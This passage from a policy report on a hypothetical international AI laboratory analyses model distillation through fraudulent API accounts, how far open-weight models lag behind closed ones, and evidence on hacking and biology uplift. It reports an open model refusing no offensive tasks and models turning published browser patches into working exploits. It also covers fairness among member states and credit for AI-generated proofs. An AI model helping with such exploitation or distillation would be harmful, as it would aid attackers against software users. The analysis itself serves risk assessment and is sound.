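| Published methods | Open | Partly closed, as many engineers learn them | Usually closed | Closed if the panel acts early |
| Copying through use | Open | Limited to members and paying customers | Open to customers | Limited to vetted users |
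| Theft | Little left to steal | Open wherever a member holds a copy | Depends on the owner's security | Harder, because of stronger security |

None of these rules stops other researchers from making the same discovery independently.

### Distillation

Copying a model through use usually means distillation. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Getting people to write these answers would be expensive. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 to get from a model.

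The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its knowledge. Distillation works better for reasoning, because the answers can include the reasoning steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a smaller model improved more when trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1 model, than when trained the way R1 was.

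A facility that offers API access can check its customers' identities, limit their use and hide the model's reasoning. These measures slow distillation, but a determined company can spread its requests over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 answers per account, a number that a busy customer might request.

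On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

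Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation explains Chinese models' narrowing of the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI model newsletter Interconnects, suggests that release schedules matter most. American companies often test a model for months before releasing it, and Chinese companies use those months to keep improving theirs.

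Mythos provides a rough test. Only selected organisations could use it at first, so outsiders had few of its answers to copy. Four months after Mythos was announced, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judges that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos's hacking ability. That suggests distillation isn't the whole explanation. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public in the meantime, and Z.ai could have learned from that or from other companies' models.

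Withholding public API access to a joint facility's model should delay rivals substantially if they catch up mainly by distillation, but it will do little if they catch up mainly through their own research.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between closed and open models in days. It took an open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI abilities and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

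Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day, as it does until somebody releases a better open model, so the launch-day figure is the most favorable one for open models.

The lag is longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag of two slightly older open models at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

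It's not clear that the general lag is shrinking too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) drew a line through one index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka later published his figure of 93 days. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

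The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so a facility should probably give more weight to private tests when estimating what an attacker could do.

These figures all compare publicly available models, but the delay from withholding a model begins when its training ends. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on the company's own index of abilities. The strongest model it had released by early December scored 179.4. Open models are therefore at least a couple of months further behind the best existing model than behind the best public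 one.

### When a method is more sensitive than a model

A training method may be more sensitive than the model weights, which people usually worry about most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 凤凰网 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any one training run.

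Many governments could afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes about 69 million GPU hours, or roughly €140 million at €2 an hour. The European Future AI Initiative, with its reported 100 million GPU hours a year, would have enough for one such run a year. Such a laboratory lacks the knowledge of how to use those hours well. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource, because the experiments that lead to a good method also use a lot of it.

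The value of a method can be measured in months of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose the invented laboratory's training method cuts the computing power needed tenfold. At the estimated rate, a tenfold reduction would ordinarily take about 1.29 years, so a rival who learns the method gains roughly 15 months of progress at once. An open developer who copied the best model's weights would gain perhaps four months, and those weights would soon be out of date.

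Some methods also improve models that people already have. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. If a facility judged a model safe and published its weights, a method published later could make every copy more dangerous.

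OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper on how to train one. Raschka counts 130 days between the release of the first version of o1 and that of R1, so secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of a little over four months. After DeepSeek's paper came out, any competent team could try DeepSeek's method on its own model.

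There are good reasons not to treat every method as a secret. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10 percent in a small run and makes a huge one four times as efficient. Publishing such a technique would help rival companies and governments much more than a criminal gang.

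A paper may also leave out what matters most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of the figure Kaplan gives, so they probably missed design improvements that work only at scale. Still, a facility that published its model design but kept its cleaned data would withhold much of the advantage.

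AI companies guard their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the outside evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could reflect concern for safety, but any company would want the same for commercial reasons.

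Whether a model's weights or the method for training it is more sensitive depends on whom the facility is worried about. A criminal group can run a stolen model but can't train one, so protecting the weights matters most against criminals. A hostile government can train its own models and would gain more from the method. Criminals would benefit from the method only after somebody had used it to train a model and published the weights.

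### What six months of delay is worth

Suppose making a model generally available brings a 2 percent chance each year of serious misuse that wouldn't otherwise happen. If someone else publishes an equally capable model after six months, withholding the first model avoids half a year of that risk, or about one percentage point. After that, the risk exists whatever the facility does. The delay continues if a rival matches the model but offers it only through a well-guarded API.

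Withholding also delays defensive uses. Suppose hospitals and software maintainers could use a public model to repair enough flaws to lower the risk of attacks that happen anyway by one percentage point a year. The table shows, in percentage points, what withholding gains and loses for different lags.

| Time until others publish an equal model | Misuse avoided | Protection lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
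| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The gain and the loss grow at the same rate, so a short lag makes the decision less important but doesn't reverse it. The prospect that others will catch up soon is therefore not enough reason for a facility to publish. Publishing would be better at any lag if the protection were worth more than two points a year.

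The lag does matter if withholding has drawbacks that are the same however long the delay, such as the review itself and quarrels with member states. If those drawbacks are as bad as 0.3 points of risk, withholding is worthwhile for a six-month delay but not for a three-month one.

The facility can keep most of the defensive uses by giving vetted defenders access first. If that cuts the protection lost over six months from 0.5 points to 0.1, the net gain rises to 0.9. The defenders' repairs also remain useful after someone else publishes. If they halve the yearly risk of misuse for the first year after that, they reduce the risk by another full point, as much as a six-month delay does by itself.

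These results depend heavily on the 2 percent figure, which is invented. If the true figure is 0.2 percent, the protection lost by withholding outweighs the misuse avoided, so the facility should publish.

### Evidence on the added risk of open release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some models would soon be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers access. With ordinary software, openness tends to help defenders, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it for everyone, but a repair to a model doesn't reach the copies already in circulation. The argument was mostly a forecast, since the open models of 2023 could do little serious harm.

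Critics replied that what matters is how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine and existing software. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured this added risk.

#### Hacking

There is now much more evidence on hacking than in 2023. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known software flaws, higher than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners but has since published the weights. Axios also reports that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

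In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish repairs in the source code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. The model turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. One attack could take files from a user's computer if the user just visited a website. This weakens the usual assumption that publishing a repair makes people safer at once.

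Safeguards on open models offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks.

Lambert gives the best evidence on the other side. In early April people predicted that Mythos would be a disaster in the wrong hands. By October the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He concluded that an open Mythos would have brought "an acceleration" in attacks rather than "a step change in risk". An attacker who has found a flaw still has to reach a victim, avoid detection and get something of value out.

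Later that month security researchers disclosed several critical flaws, including two in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. Lambert largely kept to his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" had perhaps been the wrong word for what was coming. The researchers had found the PHP flaws with models from OpenAI and Google, so the flaws are weak evidence against open models in particular. Nobody had reported mass exploitation of the PHP flaws by 26 October.

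Closed models also still had abilities that open ones lacked. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. If so, withholding was still keeping some hacking ability from attackers.

#### Biology

For biology, the evidence comes mainly from trials that compare people with and without access to an AI model. In 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

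In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

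That trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give novices the skills of a virologist, but it can't rule out a modest effect, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The people most likely to succeed with a biological weapon may not be novices. A trained biologist who lacks one skill might gain more from a model, and neither trial tested such people.

On present evidence, open release adds a real risk in hacking, though so far a smaller one than many people feared. The added risk in biology remains uncertain. Since the harm there could be far greater, and a virus can't be patched like a software flaw, a facility can reasonably withhold biological results on weaker evidence than it would need for hacking results.

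### A facility at the frontier and one behind it

If the hypothetical laboratory has the best model in the world, withholding the weights delays the spread of its capabilities by roughly the whole lag, which is about four months in general and six or seven for hacking. Publishing them would end the lag for everyone at once. Closed companies could also study the model, so publication might speed up progress at the frontier.

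If the laboratory itself trails the best closed models, withholding its results delays the spread of capabilities only by its lead over the models anyone can download. For a laboratory three months behind, that delay would be about one month for general capabilities and three and a half months for hacking. On the 2 percent assumption, this avoids about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points of risk, respectively. A laboratory five months behind would have a general model no better than the downloadable ones, so keeping it secret would achieve almost nothing.

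This makes openness an easier choice for most of the proposed public laboratories than for the leading companies. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude closely follows the design of an earlier open model, so its release is unlikely to have given attackers anything new.

However, a laboratory whose general model lags behind the best may still be ahead on a particular result. It may be the only one with a list of unusually toxic molecules, or a tool tuned to the software in hospital scanners. It may also discover a training method that nobody else has. If it published that method, the companies with the best models could immediately use it to improve them. The panel should therefore ask how long others would need to get the particular result under review.

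### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would compare three groups: one using the internet alone, one using the best open-weight model available, and one using the model the facility may release. The difference between the last two groups' results is the risk the release would add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes a simpler version in which novices work through a simulated sequence of steps with or without a model.

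Such a trial would have to be large. If 5 percent of novices succeed with the existing open model, detecting a rise to 10 percent would take about 430 people in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all, compared with the 153 in Hong and colleagues' study. The facility could reduce the number by scoring individual steps, or by recruiting people with some training, who succeed more often. It would also have to repeat the trial as models improve, so it might make sense for several governments to share the cost.

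The facility could use a private set of tests to measure how long open-weight models lag behind its own on each hazardous ability. It would record the date its own model first passed, then run every new open-weight model on the same tests. After a few years it would know how long each restriction had delayed the spread of an ability. If open-weight models usually passed within weeks, the panel should restrict much less.

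Real incidents are harder to count, because attackers rarely reveal which model they used. Companies and governments that investigate attacks could report, in confidence, whether they found traces of an open-weight model, a closed one or neither. They could also record how long victims had left an available patch uninstalled. If serious attacks rose after the release of capable open-weight models, and mainly among organisations that hadn't had early access to the same tools, the case for withholding weights and giving defenders access first would be much stronger. If attacks rose just as much after closed releases, releasing the weights would matter less than either side assumes.

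## What is fair to contributors and to everyone else

Even if a laboratory can measure exactly how long a restriction delays an attacker, it may still have to refuse a member state something that state paid for. The state will call the refusal unfair. A poor member whose companies can't make use of the model might also call it unfair, as might a hospital abroad whose patient records were used to build the model, but each would mean something different by the word.

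Suppose the five states paid according to their national incomes, with the richest covering 40 percent of the budget and the poorest 4 percent, and the laboratory's drug now earns €100 million a year in royalties. Dividing the royalties in proportion to payment would give the richest state €40 million and the poorest €4 million. Equal rights for all members would give each state €20 million. Dividing the royalties according to need would send most of the money to wherever the sickest patients live, possibly outside the five states. Whoever supplied the data or the earlier research also has a claim to credit, whether or not they are members.

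The laboratory can't satisfy everyone out of the same €100 million, but it can apply separate rules to matters such as fees, votes, contracts and citations. Existing bodies do roughly that.

### Fees, votes and contracts at CERN and ESA

CERN charges its members according to national income. On its published scale for 2026, Germany owes 20.4 percent of the members' contributions, or 252 million Swiss francs, and Bulgaria owes 0.4 percent, or 5.2 million. That is about 3 francs per person in Germany and 0.80 in Bulgaria. The Finance Committee checks the calculation and the Council approves it, as Article VII of the Convention requires. International organisations usually work this way, according to CERN's head of finance, Sonnemann (2024), in *Finanzwesen an einer internationalen Forschungseinrichtung*. Research facilities that are legally companies tend to have fixed shares instead, and the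 host state often pays more.

CERN takes account of each member state's means when it collects money, then treats members as equals. Estonia pays less than a hundredth of what Germany pays, but each has one vote in the CERN Council, as Chatham House points out. Scientists from both countries can read the same results.

CERN treats its member states differently when it buys things. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines a state's "return coefficient" as its share of CERN's supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. If a state pays 10 percent of the budget and its companies win 8 percent of the contracts by value, its coefficient is 0.8 and CERN classes it as poorly balanced. A company from such a state can win a contract by matching the lowest bid, provided its original bid wasn't much higher. Bulgaria and France currently count as well balanced, so the test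 doesn't simply favour large economies.

The European Space Agency (ESA) applies the payment rule much more strictly, because fair return governs how it places its contracts. This can be expensive. Suppose the best supplier offers a part for €10 million, and a company in a state that has won too few contracts offers it for €13 million. If ESA buys from the second company, that state gets its return, but the members together pay €3 million more for the same satellite. ESA may also have to support two suppliers where one would do.

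In his 2024 report for the EU on European competitiveness, former European Central Bank head Mario Draghi recommended abolishing the fair return rule, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the rule protects established national companies. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) blames fragmentation in Europe's institutions and finance as well as its industry, so abolishing the rule would probably solve only part of the problem.

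ESA's members want to keep fair return. The agency's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, called it "a very fundamental rule" in European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. France, Europe's largest space power, regularly criticises the rule, and after a review by industry experts, ESA staff and governments, the agency decided to make it simpler and more flexible, de Selding reports in *ESA*. The members then pledged a record €22.1 billion for 2026 to 2028, according to Wall in *Debrief*. So fair return hasn't stopped states from paying, and it may be why some of them do. But ESA had already announced that it would relax the rule, and governments had become more worried about security, so the pledges don't show how much states would pay without it.

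An AI facility could give its members a proportional return in computing time. This avoids most of the waste, because nobody has to buy a worse part to give a state its share. The facility would still need most of its computing time for its own large training runs. If it had 100 million processor hours a year, kept 60 million for joint projects and divided the rest in proportion to what each member paid, a state that paid 10 percent of the budget would get 4 million hours.

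### A rich and a poor member with the same licence

Equal licences look fair on paper, but a licence is worth only as much as its holder can do with it.

In a hypothetical case, two members share a budget of €1 billion a year in proportion to income. One has an economy 19 times as large as the other's, so it pays €950 million and the poorer one pays €50 million. Both may use the general model as much as they like. The rich country has large data centres, thousands of software companies and many engineers, so it can use the model for 800 million processor hours a year. The poor country can use it for 8 million. In this example, each hour is worth €3 more than it costs to run.

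| | Rich member | Poor member |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | €950 million | €50 million |
| Hours of use | 800 million | 8 million |
| Benefit | €2,400 million | €24 million |
| Net gain | €1,450 million | −€26 million |
| Benefit per euro paid | €2.53 | €0.48 |

The poor member loses money on the same licence as the rich member, even though its fee took account of its income, so it would do better to leave. This assumes that the poor member is further behind the rich one in its capacity to use the model than in income. That seems plausible for AI, because data centres and software companies tend to cluster in a few rich places.

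The cheapest remedy is to lower the poor member's fee. If the rich member paid another €26 million, less than 2 percent of its gain, the poor member would break even. But that would leave the poor member no better able to use the next model. The laboratory could instead spend €20 million a year training engineers there and helping hospitals and companies adopt the model. If use rose from 8 million hours to 18 million, the poor member would come out €4 million ahead. If the programme failed, the poor member would still be losing €26 million, so a cautious finance minister would ask for the lower fee until use had risen.

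Free trade would reduce the difference, because the rich country's companies would sell products built on the model to customers in the poor country, who would benefit from them. But local companies might lose business to those products.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, provides some direct evidence that people with the same model get different results from it. In October 2026 it gave ten problems to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model that used much more computing, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions therefore cost about fifty times as much as the first seven. Poorer mathematics departments might not be able to afford that. First Proof reports concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research.

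This suggests that a joint facility should set aside some computing time for members that have little of their own, as well as giving everyone the licence. Chatham House similarly says that an AI body modelled on CERN could involve researchers from countries that lack computing resources.

### Britain's exit from Galileo

A state's claim to the results it paid for is most pressing when the state leaves, because what it funded will keep working without it.

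Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its ordinary signals for free. Its encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, resists jamming and forgery, and only government-authorised users, such as armed forces and emergency services, can receive it. While it was an EU member, the United Kingdom paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a British company built the navigation payloads for most of the satellites.

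After the British voted to leave the EU, the European Commission applied a rule that the EU had adopted in 2011, while Britain was a member, requiring countries outside the EU to have special agreements to use Galileo's encrypted signal. Companies from those countries also couldn't expect to work on the most sensitive parts of the system. The British government decided that its forces couldn't depend on a signal whose security it had no part in checking, and in November 2018 it gave up plans to use Galileo for defence. It considered building its own system, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped that idea in 2020. At the end of that year it lost access to the encrypted signal and got no refund.

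Both sides had a reasonable case. The EU could point out that Britain had won contracts and influence while it was a member, and that a secure service is safer if every user answers to the same courts and security rules. But satellites last for well over a decade, and Britain had helped pay for them expecting to use them. The founders could have settled this easily at the start, when no government knew which of them might leave, but by 2018 each side knew exactly what it stood to gain from any new rule.

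The founders of an AI facility would need to settle at least the following:

| What the departing state has | A reasonable exit term |
|---|---|
| Licences to published or patented results | It keeps them |
| API access to the general model | It keeps access for two years at the members' full price, then pays the outsiders' price |
| A share in the computers | It gets back the value of their remaining life |
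| Contracts held by its companies | They finish the work, under the same security rules |
| Data it supplied | The laboratory may keep models already trained on the data, but needs permission to train new ones |
| Restricted results | It returns or deletes its copies and stays bound by secrecy |

Suppose the computers cost €5 billion, last five years and lose value evenly. A state that paid a fifth of the price and leaves after two years has €600 million of unused value in them. The others could repay this over the remaining three years, so that they don't have to sell machines when a state leaves. The departing state should pay for its two years of access, because free access would reward leaving, as in the earlier free-riding example.

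The ITER annex lets departing members keep their licences. That would be too generous for restricted results, so the laboratory should offer those results through an API where it can. The rule on data is a compromise, because nobody can reliably remove one country's medical images from a trained model, and retraining it without them could cost more than the images are worth.

If the departing state hosts the machines, the other states need a right to keep them running for a fixed period or to move them. The EU moved a planned backup centre for Galileo's security monitoring from England to Spain, which was possible because the centre was small. Moving a large data centre could take years, so having a second site from the start would be safer.

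The treaty should also deal with expulsion. Chatham House notes that CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia wasn't a member, so there was no membership share to settle. If an AI facility expelled a full member, it could cut off that member's access at once and still refund the member for its unused share of the computers, minus the cost of any damage the member had caused. Without a refund, the remaining members would profit from the expulsion.

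### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Non-members have no claim under the payment rule because they have paid nothing, but they have other grounds for one. The sixth state has a strong claim to the repairs because the tool that finds security flaws could be used against hospitals anywhere. Its patients may need the drug more than patients in the five states do. The state may also have supplied something the laboratory needed.

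The World Health Organization (WHO) has a system for that last case. Flu laboratories around the world send virus samples to a WHO network, and manufacturers use them to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after learning that a company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It feared it wouldn't be able to afford the vaccine. After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

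The framework works through contracts. A country sends its samples to the network without charge. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that wants the samples signs an agreement with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year. The WHO distributes vaccines according to public health need, so a poor country that has sent samples doesn't have to pay to take part.

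There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the doses or whether their governments would let the doses leave the country. The contracts cover physical samples, but scientists can increasingly work from a virus's genetic sequence alone.

Governments are now trying to build something similar for other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Under it, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it donated. The details are to be set out in an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

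In May 2026 the negotiators gave themselves another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans, a "federated" one from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" one from the EU. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO. They differ on who holds the samples and sequences, on what terms others can get them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. More than 80 states have submitted draft standard contracts. The negotiators disagree on whether the annex should include such contracts or set minimum terms and leave the WHO to bargain with each manufacturer. The second option would give companies more room to negotiate their obligations down.

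Even the scope of the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex is unsettled, and in September negotiators were still discussing whether to exclude influenza viruses (Ramakrishnan, 2026, in *WHO*). In November they repeated their commitment to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

James Love, who works on access to medicines at the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, thinks the basic exchange is a mistake. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that a country has little leverage over a company that can get the same pathogen elsewhere. He adds that conditions on access slow down scientists who need to work together in an outbreak, and that tracing which sample or sequence led to which product may be technically impractical. Love would impose the duty to share when a manufacturer applies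 for authorisation or sells the product, since governments have reliable power over it then. His argument is persuasive on tracing but weaker for countries with small markets, because a company could decline to supply them.

### What AI proposals take from it

Plans for joint AI projects have adopted the idea of benefit-sharing, but much less of the contract behind it. The Center for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) lists benefit-sharing among nine features of a facility with a budget of €35 billion over three years. The benefits would be shared among participating governments and businesses, but the paper leaves the arrangements for a later publication. MacAskill's draft treaty goes further by giving a share of the profits to non-member countries in good standing, though they earn it by obeying rules on AI training, not by supplying anything.

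Martinet and colleagues come closer to an exchange in kind, suggesting that middle-sized economies pool specialised data and share the work of cleaning and labelling it. A country with little money could contribute speech recordings in its languages, or medical images from its hospitals. If the facility copied the influenza framework, the country would get something definite in return, such as free use of the resulting model in its public hospitals.

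Valuing each contribution exactly would mean retraining the model without it, which would often cost more than the data is worth. A published schedule of benefits would be less precise but workable. For example, a country that contributed 200,000 usable X-rays might get five years of free access to the model for its public hospitals.

Love's objections apply more strongly to AI than to viruses. Many datasets have substitutes, so a single contributor has little leverage, and even less after handing over a copy. Tracing a model's answer back to one country's images is also very hard. The facility should therefore require any company that sells access to the model to reserve a fixed share of its capacity, perhaps 5 percent, for public bodies in poor and contributing countries. The facility controls the API, so it could enforce this without tracing anything. This wouldn't work after an open release,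 when nobody controls sales, but contributors would then have the model and would mostly need help running it.

### Credit and the Yang–Mills proof

Credit is easier to give than money, because the laboratory can cite one more paper without taking anything from a member state. Credit still matters a great deal to scientists, whose jobs and grants depend on it.

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, which settles half of a famous prize problem. Lausson (2026) reports in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* that at first only five physicists could read the proof. OpenAI had asked them to check it and present it to other scientists.

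On 25 November the committee of five gave its verdict in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). It confirmed that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid. It was harder to determine whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. But the committee also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

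This was probably not an isolated lapse. First Proof's reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil raised that number to seven, which suggests that a laboratory could fix much of the problem by spending more on it, though ten problems is a small sample.

In *Quick clarification on authorship*, siliconreckoner quotes OpenAI's view that it would be misleading to claim human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated entirely. That is a fair answer to the question of who wrote the proof, but it doesn't address credit for the people whose ideas the proof uses.

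In September, after a survey that drew more than 600 replies, the mathematicians' advisory group in Princeton (AGMAI) proposed a rule for laboratories. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it asks them to search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if the model discovered it independently. The rule is sensible because it avoids arguments over whether a model trained on most of the literature absorbed an idea or worked it out again, which its makers usually can't tell.

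AGMAI also calls for laboratories to pay for efforts to understand results that no human yet understands, with existing non-profit bodies deciding who gets the money. A joint facility could easily adopt both rules. Finding neutral judges of credit would be harder, because in a small field the people who know the earlier work best often wrote it. The facility could let anyone report a missing reference, and it could publish each report with its response.

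### When speed or security comes first

Some people think arguments about fairness should give way when they delay something useful. The day after news of the Yang–Mills proof, AGMAI asked OpenAI to release it. OpenAI had been waiting for a computer-checkable version, which it said was complete. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted the group's statement that understanding should develop "in the open, with everyone given the same access". A quick release would also have served equal access, but the committee wanted time to check both the proof and its credit to earlier work.

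The committee kept to its plan. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones, and hoped to release the formal proof the following week. Later that month they defended a short, fixed delay, saying it had exposed real shortcomings. But they also accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. Until physicists could discuss the matter openly, they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed. That is a good compromise on credit, because the laboratory can correct a missing citation a month later but can't make up for the month other scientists would lose by waiting.

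Delay would be much more damaging if the parties negotiated how to share benefits after each discovery. Governments will have spent two years on the pandemic annex if they finish it in May 2027. A model that loses half its value every six months would lose 94 percent of it in that time. Ramakrishnan reports that some delegations told the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, that they saw no reason to rush given the stakes. They may be right about a treaty meant to last for decades, but the parties to an AI facility have to agree on a formula before it starts work, then apply it to each new model without reopening the talks.

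Supporters of putting security first have a stronger argument, because giving every member an equal right to a dangerous tool creates more places from which it can leak. If the panel decides that no member may hold a copy of the tool that finds security flaws, a state that paid for a fifth of it has no good claim to one. It does have a claim to the repairs, and to a lower fee if other members benefit more from the tool than it does. Similarly, the EU could have kept Galileo's encrypted signal from Britain for security reasons and paid back part of the £1.2 billion.
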